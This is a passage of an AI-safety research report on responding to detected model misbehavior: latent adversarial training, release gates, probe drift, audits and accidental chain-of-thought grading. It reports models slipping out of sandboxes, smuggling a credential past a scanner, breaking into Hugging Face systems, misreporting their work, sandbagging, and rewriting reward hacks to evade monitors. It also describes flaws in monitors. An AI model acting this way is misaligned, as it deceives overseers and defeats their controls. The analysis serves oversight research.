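The LAT studies above cover harmful requests, planted backdoors, private information or unwanted knowledge. There appears to be no published test of LAT on deception, sandbagging or reward hacking. This is a serious gap for a developer responding to detected misbehavior, because a model that hacks its reward has learned the behavior from its own successes, unlike a jailbroken model, which does what its user asks. The backdoor results are the closest evidence, and they come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

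### Whether LAT selects for concealment

LAT has a clear advantage over a penalty because its loss doesn't depend on whether a detector flags what the model currently writes. The model therefore can't lower the loss by making its misbehavior harder to flag. LAT also trains on fixed completions, as Cundy and Gleave did with DPO, so the model can't try variations until one escapes the detector.

The detector still has some influence if its flags supply the bad examples, because LAT would then train the model directly against only the exploits that the detector recognizes. Any protection against the others would depend on generalization. As with repairing only flagged loopholes, the exploits that remained would tend to be the ones the detector misses. LAT's loss does not reward those exploits, but later reinforcement learning would if the loopholes were still open, so LAT can supplement repairing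 the tasks but cannot replace it.

LAT is sensitive to the bound and the choice of layers, so a developer may have to try many combinations. Using the detector to choose between them would have the drawback described earlier, so it is better to use a separate measure of misbehavior, such as an execution check.

Another risk is that the misbehavior survives outside the range of disturbances used in training. LAT directly trains the model to behave well only when the disturbance is no larger than ε. Misbehavior that depends on a larger or different change in the activations could therefore remain and become harder to find, because milder tests would no longer bring it out. Raising ε covers more cases but may damage the model's ordinary abilities.

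In the backdoor experiments, the triggers still had some effect after LAT, and in the earlier study some backdoors became stronger. Both results are consistent with this concern, but neither shows that LAT taught a model to conceal anything. The models had their backdoors before LAT, and the researchers measured the behavior itself, not whether a detector could still recognize it. Measuring concealment would require applying LAT to a model that already misbehaves, using ground truth to count the misbehavior that remains, and comparing a detector's recall before and after. No published study appears to have done this.

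### What happens to existing probes

LAT is designed to change how a model responds to its activations, so a probe trained on the original model may stop working even if training doesn't reward evading it. The representation drift described earlier came from penalties based on the probe, but LAT could cause a similar loss of probe accuracy as a side effect of ordinary parameter changes.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured this side effect for other kinds of training. Duan trained probes on two small models, updated the models in 12 ways, and retested the unchanged probes. The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. In 14% of cases it ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.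 Compressing the models by storing their weights less precisely caused a large drop in only about 2% of cases.

The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect private information, but in only 8% for probes related to refusal. Duan recovered most of the lost accuracy by training new probes on the updated models, so the information was usually still there in a changed form. Realigning the activations without new labels also repaired all 111 damaged cases he tried to fix.

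That study's updates didn't include LAT, but Assogba and colleagues implemented LAT with LoRA, so similar damage is plausible. The damage could be worse, because LAT trains the model to resist changes in its activations that lead to bad behavior, and a probe for that behavior may rely on the same changes. It could also be milder. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), a study of Llama-2-7B, concludes that LAT improves how the model represents refusal, which might make refusal easier for a new probe to detect. But a developer still wouldn't know whether an old probe for deception works.

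Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after test of deception or reward-hacking probes on a model trained with LAT. To run one, a developer would score a stored set of confirmed good and bad transcripts with the old probe on the model before and after LAT, then train a new probe on the updated model. If the old probe fails on the updated model and the new one succeeds, the representation has moved but remains readable. If both fail, the developer has lost a way to monitor the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested new probes after a different method, which trains directly against continually updated probes, and found that they could still detect the property.

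## Keeping the detector for release decisions

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use the detector only to decide whether to deploy, restrict or withhold the model. Training has ended by then, so the model can't adapt to the result. But if the developer keeps producing candidates until one passes, this process can still select for a model that hides its misbehavior.

### Setting up the gate

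The developer chooses a held-out detector, a set of test tasks and a threshold for failure before seeing any results. A developer who sets the threshold afterwards can usually find one that the candidate model passes.

The threshold should apply to confirmed violations, because even a model that never misbehaves gets some false flags. Suppose reviewers check every flag, and the developer wants evidence that the model misbehaves in fewer than one episode in 1,000. If the detector catches every violation, 3,000 episodes with no confirmed violations support that claim with about 95% confidence. If it catches only half of them, the same result supports only a limit of one in 500. If the model hides all its misbehavior from the detector, there will be no confirmed violations however often it misbehaves, and running more test episodes won't help.

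The people who tune the training should learn as little as possible from the gate. If they see the flagged transcripts rather than just a "fail", they can learn what the detector recognizes. They might then adjust the rewards or the data until such transcripts disappear, without intending to evade the detector. The model shouldn't see the verdicts either. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents evidence that a model can learn about a detector from the detector's past verdicts alone.

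This secrecy keeps the transcripts from the training team, and they may be the best evidence of what went wrong. The developer can reduce this problem by keeping two sets of detectors, one that the training team uses freely and one that a separate team uses only for release decisions. If a failure is serious enough that the training team needs the details, the separate team shares them and stops using the detector that found it, so the next candidate needs a new one.

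The developer should also decide in advance what a failure leads to. There are four main options:

- **Restricted use.** The developer limits who can use the model or what it can do, and monitors it. This suits a model whose violations occur only in tasks that the limits can block.
- **An earlier checkpoint.** This helps if the misbehavior appeared late in training. Running the gate on every checkpoint and releasing the first to pass would be another way of selecting for a pass, so the developer should pick the checkpoint on other evidence, such as an execution check that shows when hacking began.
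- **A new run.** The developer trains another candidate, with the same recipe or a changed one.
- **No release.** The developer keeps the model for research or abandons it.

A written rule makes it harder for a developer to choose the most convenient option after a failure, but the developer can still rewrite the rule. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

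### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 50% of the models a training recipe produces are sound. Another 45% are openly bad, meaning that they misbehave in ways the detector usually recognizes, and 5% conceal their misbehavior. The gate passes every sound model, 10% of the openly bad ones and every concealing one. The share of passing models that are bad is then

(0.1 × openly bad + concealing) / (sound + 0.1 × openly bad + concealing).

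Out of 1,000 candidates, 500 sound models pass, along with 45 openly bad ones and 50 that conceal their misbehavior. So about 16% of the models that pass (95 of 595) are bad, compared with half of all candidates.

Passing the same gate is much weaker evidence that a model is sound when the training recipe is worse. For example, a worse recipe might produce 100 sound models, 850 openly bad ones and 50 concealing ones out of 1,000 candidates. If all the sound and concealing models pass, along with 85 of the openly bad ones, then 135 of the 235 passing models are bad, or about 57%. A developer therefore can't judge a pass by the detector's error rates alone.

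Even if the gate caught every openly bad model, 9% of passing models would still be bad with the first recipe and 33% with the second, all of them concealing. Reducing these shares further requires a different detector that recognizes some of the concealing models. With the first recipe, adding a detector that caught half of them would lower the share of passing models that are bad from 16% to 12%.

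All these percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows how many real candidates conceal misbehavior.

### Trying again with the same recipe

After a failure, the developer might train another model with the same recipe and a new random seed. If the results are independent, every candidate is equally likely to be bad before testing, so the first to pass still has a 16% or 57% chance of being bad, however many attempts it took.

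Retries raise the chance that the developer releases a model at all. With the worse recipe, a single candidate passes 23.5% of the time, so the developer has a 13.5% chance of releasing a bad model and a 76.5% chance of releasing nothing. If the developer trains up to ten candidates, the chance that one passes is 93%, and the chance of releasing a bad model rises to 53.5%. With unlimited attempts, a candidate eventually passes even if the recipe never produces a sound model. For example, if 95% of a recipe's models are openly bad and the other 5% conceal their misbehavior, 14.5% of all its models pass.

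This calculation assumes the mix is known. A developer who doesn't know how good the recipe is should also treat each failure as evidence against it. Suppose the two recipes in the example are equally likely beforehand. If the first candidate passes, it has a 28% chance of being bad. If three candidates fail and the fourth passes, the fourth has a 46% chance of being bad, because the failures make the worse recipe more likely. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance and report the failed ones along with the pass.

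### Changing the recipe to satisfy the gate

More often, the developer will change the rewards, the data or the environments before trying again. Suppose the change reduces the share of openly bad models from 45% to 25%. The effect depends on what the 20% that are no longer openly bad become. The table compares two possibilities with the original recipes.

| Recipe | Sound | Openly bad | Concealing | Candidates that pass | Passing models that are bad |
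|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 45% | 5% | 59.5% | 16% |
| Worse original | 10% | 85% | 5% | 23.5% | 57% |
| Changed, mostly towards soundness | 68% | 25% | 7% | 77.5% | 12% |
| Changed, half towards concealment | 60% | 25% | 15% | 77.5% | 23% |

Both changes raise the pass rate to 77.5%, so the pass rate doesn't distinguish them, even though one makes the released models safer on average and the other makes them more dangerous. The passing models improve only if at least about 76% of the models that stop being openly bad become sound. For the worse recipe, 38% would be enough, because so many of its passing models are already bad.

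How the developer changes the training recipe therefore matters more than how much the pass rate improves. Closing a loophole doesn't reward the model for hiding misbehavior better. Penalizing the model with a detector similar to the one used for release decisions does, and it may also teach the model to evade the release detector.

Even so, a gate gives developers only one result per candidate to use in adjusting the recipe, so it puts much less pressure on the model than a penalty on every flagged episode. If the recipe is fixed, a gate also can't create concealing models, though it can increase their share of the models that pass by a factor of at most one divided by the pass rate. In the example, their share rises from 5% to 8% with the better recipe and to 21% with the worse one.

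### Choosing between runs

When a developer has several finished runs, picking the one with the fewest flags can be worse than using a simple pass mark. Sound models get some false flags, so in the worst case, a concealing model always has the lowest count. If 5% of runs produce a concealing model, picking the lowest count would then select one 23% of the time with five runs and 40% of the time with ten. Picking at random among the runs that meet the pass mark would select one 8% of the time.

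So it is safer to use the detector only to pass or fail each run, then choose among the passing runs on other grounds. If the developer chooses the most capable model, they should measure capability on tasks with reliable checks, or the choice will favor models that are best at cheating.

### Pausing OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI has described several decisions of this kind since July 2026. In general, it doesn't keep evaluation results separate from training. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, evaluations inform its training plans as well as its launch decisions.

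OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed behavior that appeared once employees began to use the model. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only internally, on Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub, following a benchmark's instructions. In another case, a scanner blocked a login credential. The model got the credential past the scanner and wrote in its reasoning that it was working around the block.

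OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, it caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and it judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

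The findings clearly fed back into training. OpenAI reports that improving on the new evaluations led to safer behavior in actual use, but it gives no figures. The report is still encouraging because actual use is a separate test. The replay mainly shows that the monitor works on situations OpenAI already knew about. The new evaluations will no longer be held out for the next model, so a good score will be weaker evidence than the first failure was.

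The model also stated its intentions openly, which must have made the incidents much easier to understand. A penalty on the chain of thought could have removed that evidence.

### The August pause and the release of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. "Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI in advance to pausing development at that threshold. This commitment is close to the fixed consequence a gate needs, although the threshold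 measures what a model can do rather than whether it misbehaves.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller runs provided more evidence about the model's alignment.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of training and evaluation. Classifiers now check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Staff use these alarms to decide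 whether a training run should continue, and the alarms do not change the reward.

OpenAI likewise applied lessons from the incidents to training, improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behavior and training its models to be more honest about their actions. It doesn't say whether it used the monitors' verdicts in those rewards. If it did, the monitors would be less reliable for later release decisions. OpenAI also introduced better sandboxes, which don't carry this risk.

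According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on August 28. The company had by then concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and chose to release it with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company.

OpenAI based one of the tests on the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation where the incident happened and gave the model opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI had focused Astra's alignment work on respecting security restrictions and staying within its authorized scope, which this test measures. The result would be stronger evidence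 if it came from a test unrelated to the incident.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On September 28, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond what the user had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

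This is the clearest public case of a gate stopping a release because of misbehavior, but it did not end the model's development. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning and for future GPT-6 models. Starting again from the base model would discard whatever the last stage of training had taught GPT-6.1, much like returning to an earlier checkpoint. But the new training would presumably aim to fix the two failings the tests found. If OpenAI then used the same tests to decide whether to release the next model, they would no longer be independent of its training.

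OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't say whether the model shares a base with GPT-6.1, so it may not be the planned retry, but its test results can still be compared with the reasons for the earlier decision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing evaluations and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

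These changes could result from a developer adjusting its training recipe to pass its own tests. They don't show that this happened, because more capable models may recognize tests and evade monitors more easily whatever the recipe. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models improve. That claim goes beyond the evidence, but a developer should trust an unchanged score less when the model is better at recognizing tests.

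It is also unclear whether GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 faced the same standard. GPT-6.1 failed partly because it did not always report its actions honestly, while GPT-6.2 passed despite reporting obstacles less fully than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2's omissions may have been much less serious than GPT-6.1's deception, but outsiders could check whether the standard was the same only if OpenAI published its thresholds before testing.

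### A pause that led to better containment

In September 2026, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. GPT-6.1 was not one of the paused models. Training resumed on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, then fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the main change as moving frontier training and evaluation into offline environments.

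The published fixes mostly change the model's surroundings rather than its rewards. Like repairs to a task, they don't reward the model for hiding misbehavior better. But they don't change its inclination to escape, so although they make it safer to resume training, they don't justify releasing the model.

Monitors can have flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents exclude hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

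### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

A gate can also come before training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

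According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines would let the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist each veto a run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models. Otherwise, a model rejected at the gate could still influence its successors.

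The guidelines only partly separate detectors from training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they call for graders that penalise models for exploiting their environments, but say automated graders should not see the chain of thought. This would protect the reasoning as evidence, but training would still put pressure on the finished work. The guidelines also propose a blocking threshold for how often models recognize that they are being tested. Training models to stay below it might teach them to hide this recognition.

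The guidelines would make senior research managers accountable for safety cases in their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to take safety seriously, but also a reason to aim at whatever the reviewers measure. That strengthens the case for a separate team with its own held-out detector.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends reviews beyond training, so a model now needs to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. The second review's value depends on whether it can catch what the first one missed. In the earlier example with 45% openly bad models, suppose each review passes 10% of these and all of the concealing models. If the reviews' errors on the openly bad models are independent, the share of bad models among those that pass falls from 16% after the first review to about 10% after the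 second. If both reviews miss the same models, the share stays at 16%.

In December, OpenAI's leaders made a proposal that would address this problem more directly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably a detector can recognize misbehavior from the model's reasoning and actions. A model with no record of misbehavior could then fail because its detectors had become unreliable. The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the capability limits. It would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard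 to compare between laboratories.

### Training only a second attempt

A developer may want to improve the model's work without losing the detector for the gate. The untested proposal to train only a corrected second attempt, mentioned earlier, tries to do both. After a flag, the software asks the model to try again, and the training update covers only the words of the new attempt:

update = advantage of the second attempt × gradient of log-probability of the second attempt.

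The first attempt affects the update only as context, but training could still change how the model makes first attempts, because the same parameters produce first and later attempts.

A variant prevents this by confining the training to an adapter that the software switches on only after the detector flags an attempt. The training therefore doesn't change first attempts, and the detector can judge them as well as it did before.

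The model may still hide misbehavior in some of its corrections, but the developer knows which tasks to check. Suppose the detector flags 500 of 10,000 tasks, and the model corrects 400 of them but hides its misbehavior in the other 100. If reviewers closely examine 50 of those 500, they should find about ten bad ones. If a penalty on first attempts had instead spread 100 hidden violations across all 10,000 tasks, reviewers examining 50 tasks would have only about a 40% chance of finding any.

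The method does not address misbehavior that the detector misses on the first attempt, and it does not improve the underlying model's behavior. A developer using it would need to apply the release gate to first attempts, where the detector's verdicts have not affected training, and judge the corrections with a different detector.

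## Checking whether the model has learned to conceal

After most responses, the detector flags fewer episodes. The flag rate depends on how often the model misbehaves and on how well the detector works:

flag rate = misbehavior rate × recall + honest rate × false-positive rate.

A developer who sees only the flag rate can't tell which of these changed.

### Why a falling flag rate is ambiguous

Suppose flags fall from 9% to 1% of episodes after a response, while an independent audit finds that misbehavior fell only from 10% to 8%. If every flag is correct, the figures are as follows.

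| Share of episodes | Before the response | After the response |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9% | 1% |
| Misbehavior found by the audit | 10% | 8% |
| Misbehavior the detector missed | 1% | 7% |
| Recall (flagged share of misbehavior) | 90% | 12.5% |

These recall figures are upper limits because some flags may be false. If the detector flags 0.5% of honest episodes, actual recall fell from about 86% to about 7%.

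The row for missed misbehavior is the most informative. The missed share rose from about 1% to 7%, which means the model now misbehaves more often in ways the detector doesn't flag. If the response had only removed the kinds of misbehavior the detector recognizes, the missed share would have stayed near 1%.

A small audit is enough to reveal a drop in recall this large. Among 200 randomly chosen episodes, about 16 would contain misbehavior. A detector with 90% recall would flag about 14 of them, and one with 12.5% recall would flag two. Confirming that the rate of misbehavior fell from 10% to 8% would take several thousand episodes.

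Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a model can score low on a detector and still misbehave often. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short programming problems that it could pass by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. Two of their detectors estimated how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, because it tends to settle early when it hacks in this environment. The researchers used each detector as a penalty in three training runs that differed only in random seed. The median score at the end was zero in all six runs, but the share of hacks ranged from 9% to 94%. Each detector had runs near both ends of that range.

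Their third detector, a probe, scored almost zero from the first recorded step, and all three of its runs ended with at least 95% hacks. The probe barely worked because the training software read it at a different point in the text from where the researchers had tested it, not because the model had learned to evade it. A developer can catch this kind of fault before training by scoring known hacks with the exact software that training will use.

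### Measuring misbehavior another way

The first check is to measure misbehavior with a method the detector doesn't use. Zhou and Tao ran each program on two tests that the model never saw, and this was the only measurement that separated the runs with few hacks from the others. They also read 90 failed attempts from the runs with few hacks and judged that 88 were genuine efforts to solve the problem, which makes it less likely that hacking was rare only because the model had stopped trying.

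Hidden tests still miss some cheating, because a program that hard-codes enough answers could pass two extra tests and count as honest. Using a second language model as the judge is a weaker substitute for hidden tests, since in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, judges that took no part in training also lost accuracy.

When misbehavior can't be checked by running code, people have to read transcripts, and they should choose some of them without the detector's help. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that its researchers spent tens of hours reviewing transcripts by hand. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches and other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores, and found few important cases that the automated scoring had missed. However, random sampling is poor at finding rare behavior. If one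 episode in 1,000 contains a violation, a random sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including one.

The audit also has to stay independent while the developer acts on its findings. Anthropic describes an arrangement like the division of data into training, validation and test sets, in which it doesn't train against its monitoring and audits or use them to tune a remedy. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple, separate evaluation that reproduces it, adjust the remedy using that evaluation, and take the training data from a third source. This reduces the risk that a remedy only improves the test score, although Anthropic acknowledges that the original findings still influence training indirectly.

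### Tracking recall on confirmed cases

The next check is to measure the detector's recall on confirmed cases at several points in training. A transcript judge needs new cases at each point, because its verdicts on a stored set of transcripts will stay much the same however much the model changes, and so can't reveal concealment. Zhou and Tao didn't keep intermediate checkpoints or the raw scores from each step, so they could describe how their runs ended but not when the scores stopped tracking behavior.

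Stored cases are still useful for finding weaknesses in advance. Anthropic ran a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, and it detected about 90% of them often enough that they would have counted as a severe issue in training. The company then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reliably detected hacks to make them harder to detect. After a single attempt, detection rates fell by 1 to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold.

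Anthropic considers the test with repeated attempts unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against this monitor. By the same reasoning, a developer who does use a detector as a penalty should give that test's result more weight. Reinforcement learning also gives the model many attempts, though it doesn't show the model the monitor's reasoning.

A fall in the detector's recall doesn't prove that the response to misbehavior caused it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that training on a flawed reward can by itself make a model's reasoning hard to monitor. On a measure where 1 is best, no combination of model and task scored above 0.34, mainly because the judge missed hacks. In some coding runs, the reasoning had shrunk to short phrases that revealed little. A developer therefore needs a comparison run with the same rewards but without the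 response. If recall falls equally in both runs, something other than the response is causing the fall.

This check depends on the audit that confirms the cases. If the detector and the audit both miss a kind of misbehavior, recall will look higher than it is. The recall estimate also becomes less precise as misbehavior gets rarer, because an audit of 1,000 episodes finds only about ten cases when the rate is 1%.

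### Comparing the stated reasoning with the code

If the model says it will fix a function and then submits a program that returns hard-coded answers, its reasoning no longer describes its work. Agreement between reasoning and code collapsed when Lu and colleagues tested a penalty based on the model's reasoning, so a drop in agreement can be a sensitive warning of concealment.

Agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer doesn't show whether the reasoning affects the answer. One test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, it wasn't relying on meaning hidden in the exact wording.

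The comparison can miss an exploit simple enough to carry out without reasoning about it, or a bias that the model never mentions. In one task of *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the misbehavior was a preference based on a model's identity. The reasoning rarely mentioned this bias, and a stronger judge found no more of it than a weaker one.

Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning. But it claims that if a topic is missing from Mythos Preview's written reasoning, the model probably isn't reasoning about it in many sequential steps. If so, comparing written reasoning with actions is better suited to finding elaborate plans than short, familiar exploits.

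### Measuring representation drift

If the detector is a probe, the developer should also measure representation drift as Wong and colleagues did, by running the probe on the original model's activations for the same text. Suppose the probe gives confirmed hacks an average score of 0.9 early in training and 0.4 later, but gives the later hacks 0.7 on the original model's activations. Changes in the hacks' text account for 0.2 of the fall, and representation drift accounts for the other 0.3.

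If the activations have drifted, a new probe trained on the current model may work. If the text has changed, the probe has to be trained on examples of the new kind of misbehavior.

Drift can appear without any hacking, so it is evidence about the detector, not about how often the model misbehaves. When Zhou and Tao compared probe scores on the original and trained models, they found changes in both the text and the activations, but neither change corresponded to how much the model hacked. Drift doesn't matter for a detector that reads only text.

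### Testing unrepaired tasks and varied contexts

A model can stop misbehaving on the tasks a developer repaired but keep misbehaving on others, as happened after the late rescue by Lu and colleagues. The developer should therefore reserve some exploitable tasks for testing and exclude them from both training and repair.

Whether a model misbehaves can also depend on the context in which it is tested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior misbehaves in many unrelated situations. They tested three remedies that developers might use: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts to make the bad behavior acceptable. All three made models look much better on standard questions, but the misbehavior came back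 when the questions contained cues from the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Most of the other experiments used examples of insecure code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to code.

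| Training | Model | Standard questions | Same questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

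In the first three rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. In the last row, it was a note that the answer was for a class.

Training on good examples afterwards worked best here, but 0.41% of answers still showed the misbehavior, which would be easy to overlook. At that rate, a test with 100 answers has a 66% chance of finding none. The misbehavior was also concentrated in two of the eight questions, so an average across all eight may not show where the problem is.

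Inoculation prompting, which requests the bad behavior during training, had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues used it on training data that otherwise made GPT-4.1 claim to be Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in a particular format. After inoculation, most models almost never did so when there was no system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the training prompt was present. Some models also made the claim under prompts that only loosely resembled the training prompt, including one that told them not to adopt unexpected characters.

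These models learned from fixed examples. Reinforcement learning may produce a weaker effect because the model learns from its own attempts. In a test that imitated this, GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses gave misaligned answers 12% of the time under the training prompt, compared with 22% when trained on another model's responses. The misbehavior disappeared under prompts that only resembled the training prompt. A second model showed a similar improvement, but a third did not.

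These results show that a test can miss misbehavior because its prompts lack the right cue, but not that the models learned to evade a detector. A developer can look for such cues by taking details from the flagged episodes, such as the file layout, output format or wording of the instructions, and adding them to unrelated test questions. Asking each question with and without the detail shows whether it changes the model's behavior.

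Nobody can test every context. Anthropic deliberately trained a model that would insert bugs into code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed this model, but its monitoring of actual use detected the harmful behavior.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools indicated that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral testing, Mythos Preview suspected a test but didn't write this down. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this suspicion and reran its evaluations, some kinds of misbehavior, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, but deception changed little. Monitoring real use avoids artificial tests, but the rare situations in which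 the model would misbehave may not come up.

### When companies graded the reasoning by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed a model's reasoning to the reward during training, and then had to ask whether this had made the reasoning less revealing. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it still did not train on the chain of thought. Its April 2026 risk update disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to graphical interface tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

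Anthropic doesn't know how much this error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without writing its thoughts down. In one evaluation, the model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On a similar evaluation, it did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting. The higher success rate in the first evaluation could come from the exposed reasoning or from greater general ability, and Anthropic reports no comparison run without the error that would separate the two.

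Redwood Research argues that a few hours of checking should have been enough to find the error in the earlier models. At a rate of 8%, a random sample of 100 inputs to the reward code would almost certainly contain an exposed chain of thought. An even earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and a sample of that size would have had at most a 1% chance of including it. For errors this rare, Redwood Research suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

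In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. But in May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. An automated scan of past training runs had found that some graders could read the chain of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant.

OpenAI ran several tests and found no clear loss of monitorability, as Redwood Research describes in its review:

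- **The graders.** OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards.
- **The models.** A general score for how well a judge can detect behavior from the reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, with no effect on the score, but didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
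- **Deliberate grading.** In separate experiments, OpenAI trained models with graders that read the reasoning and found no substantial change in the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments affected more episodes than the accident had in any released model.

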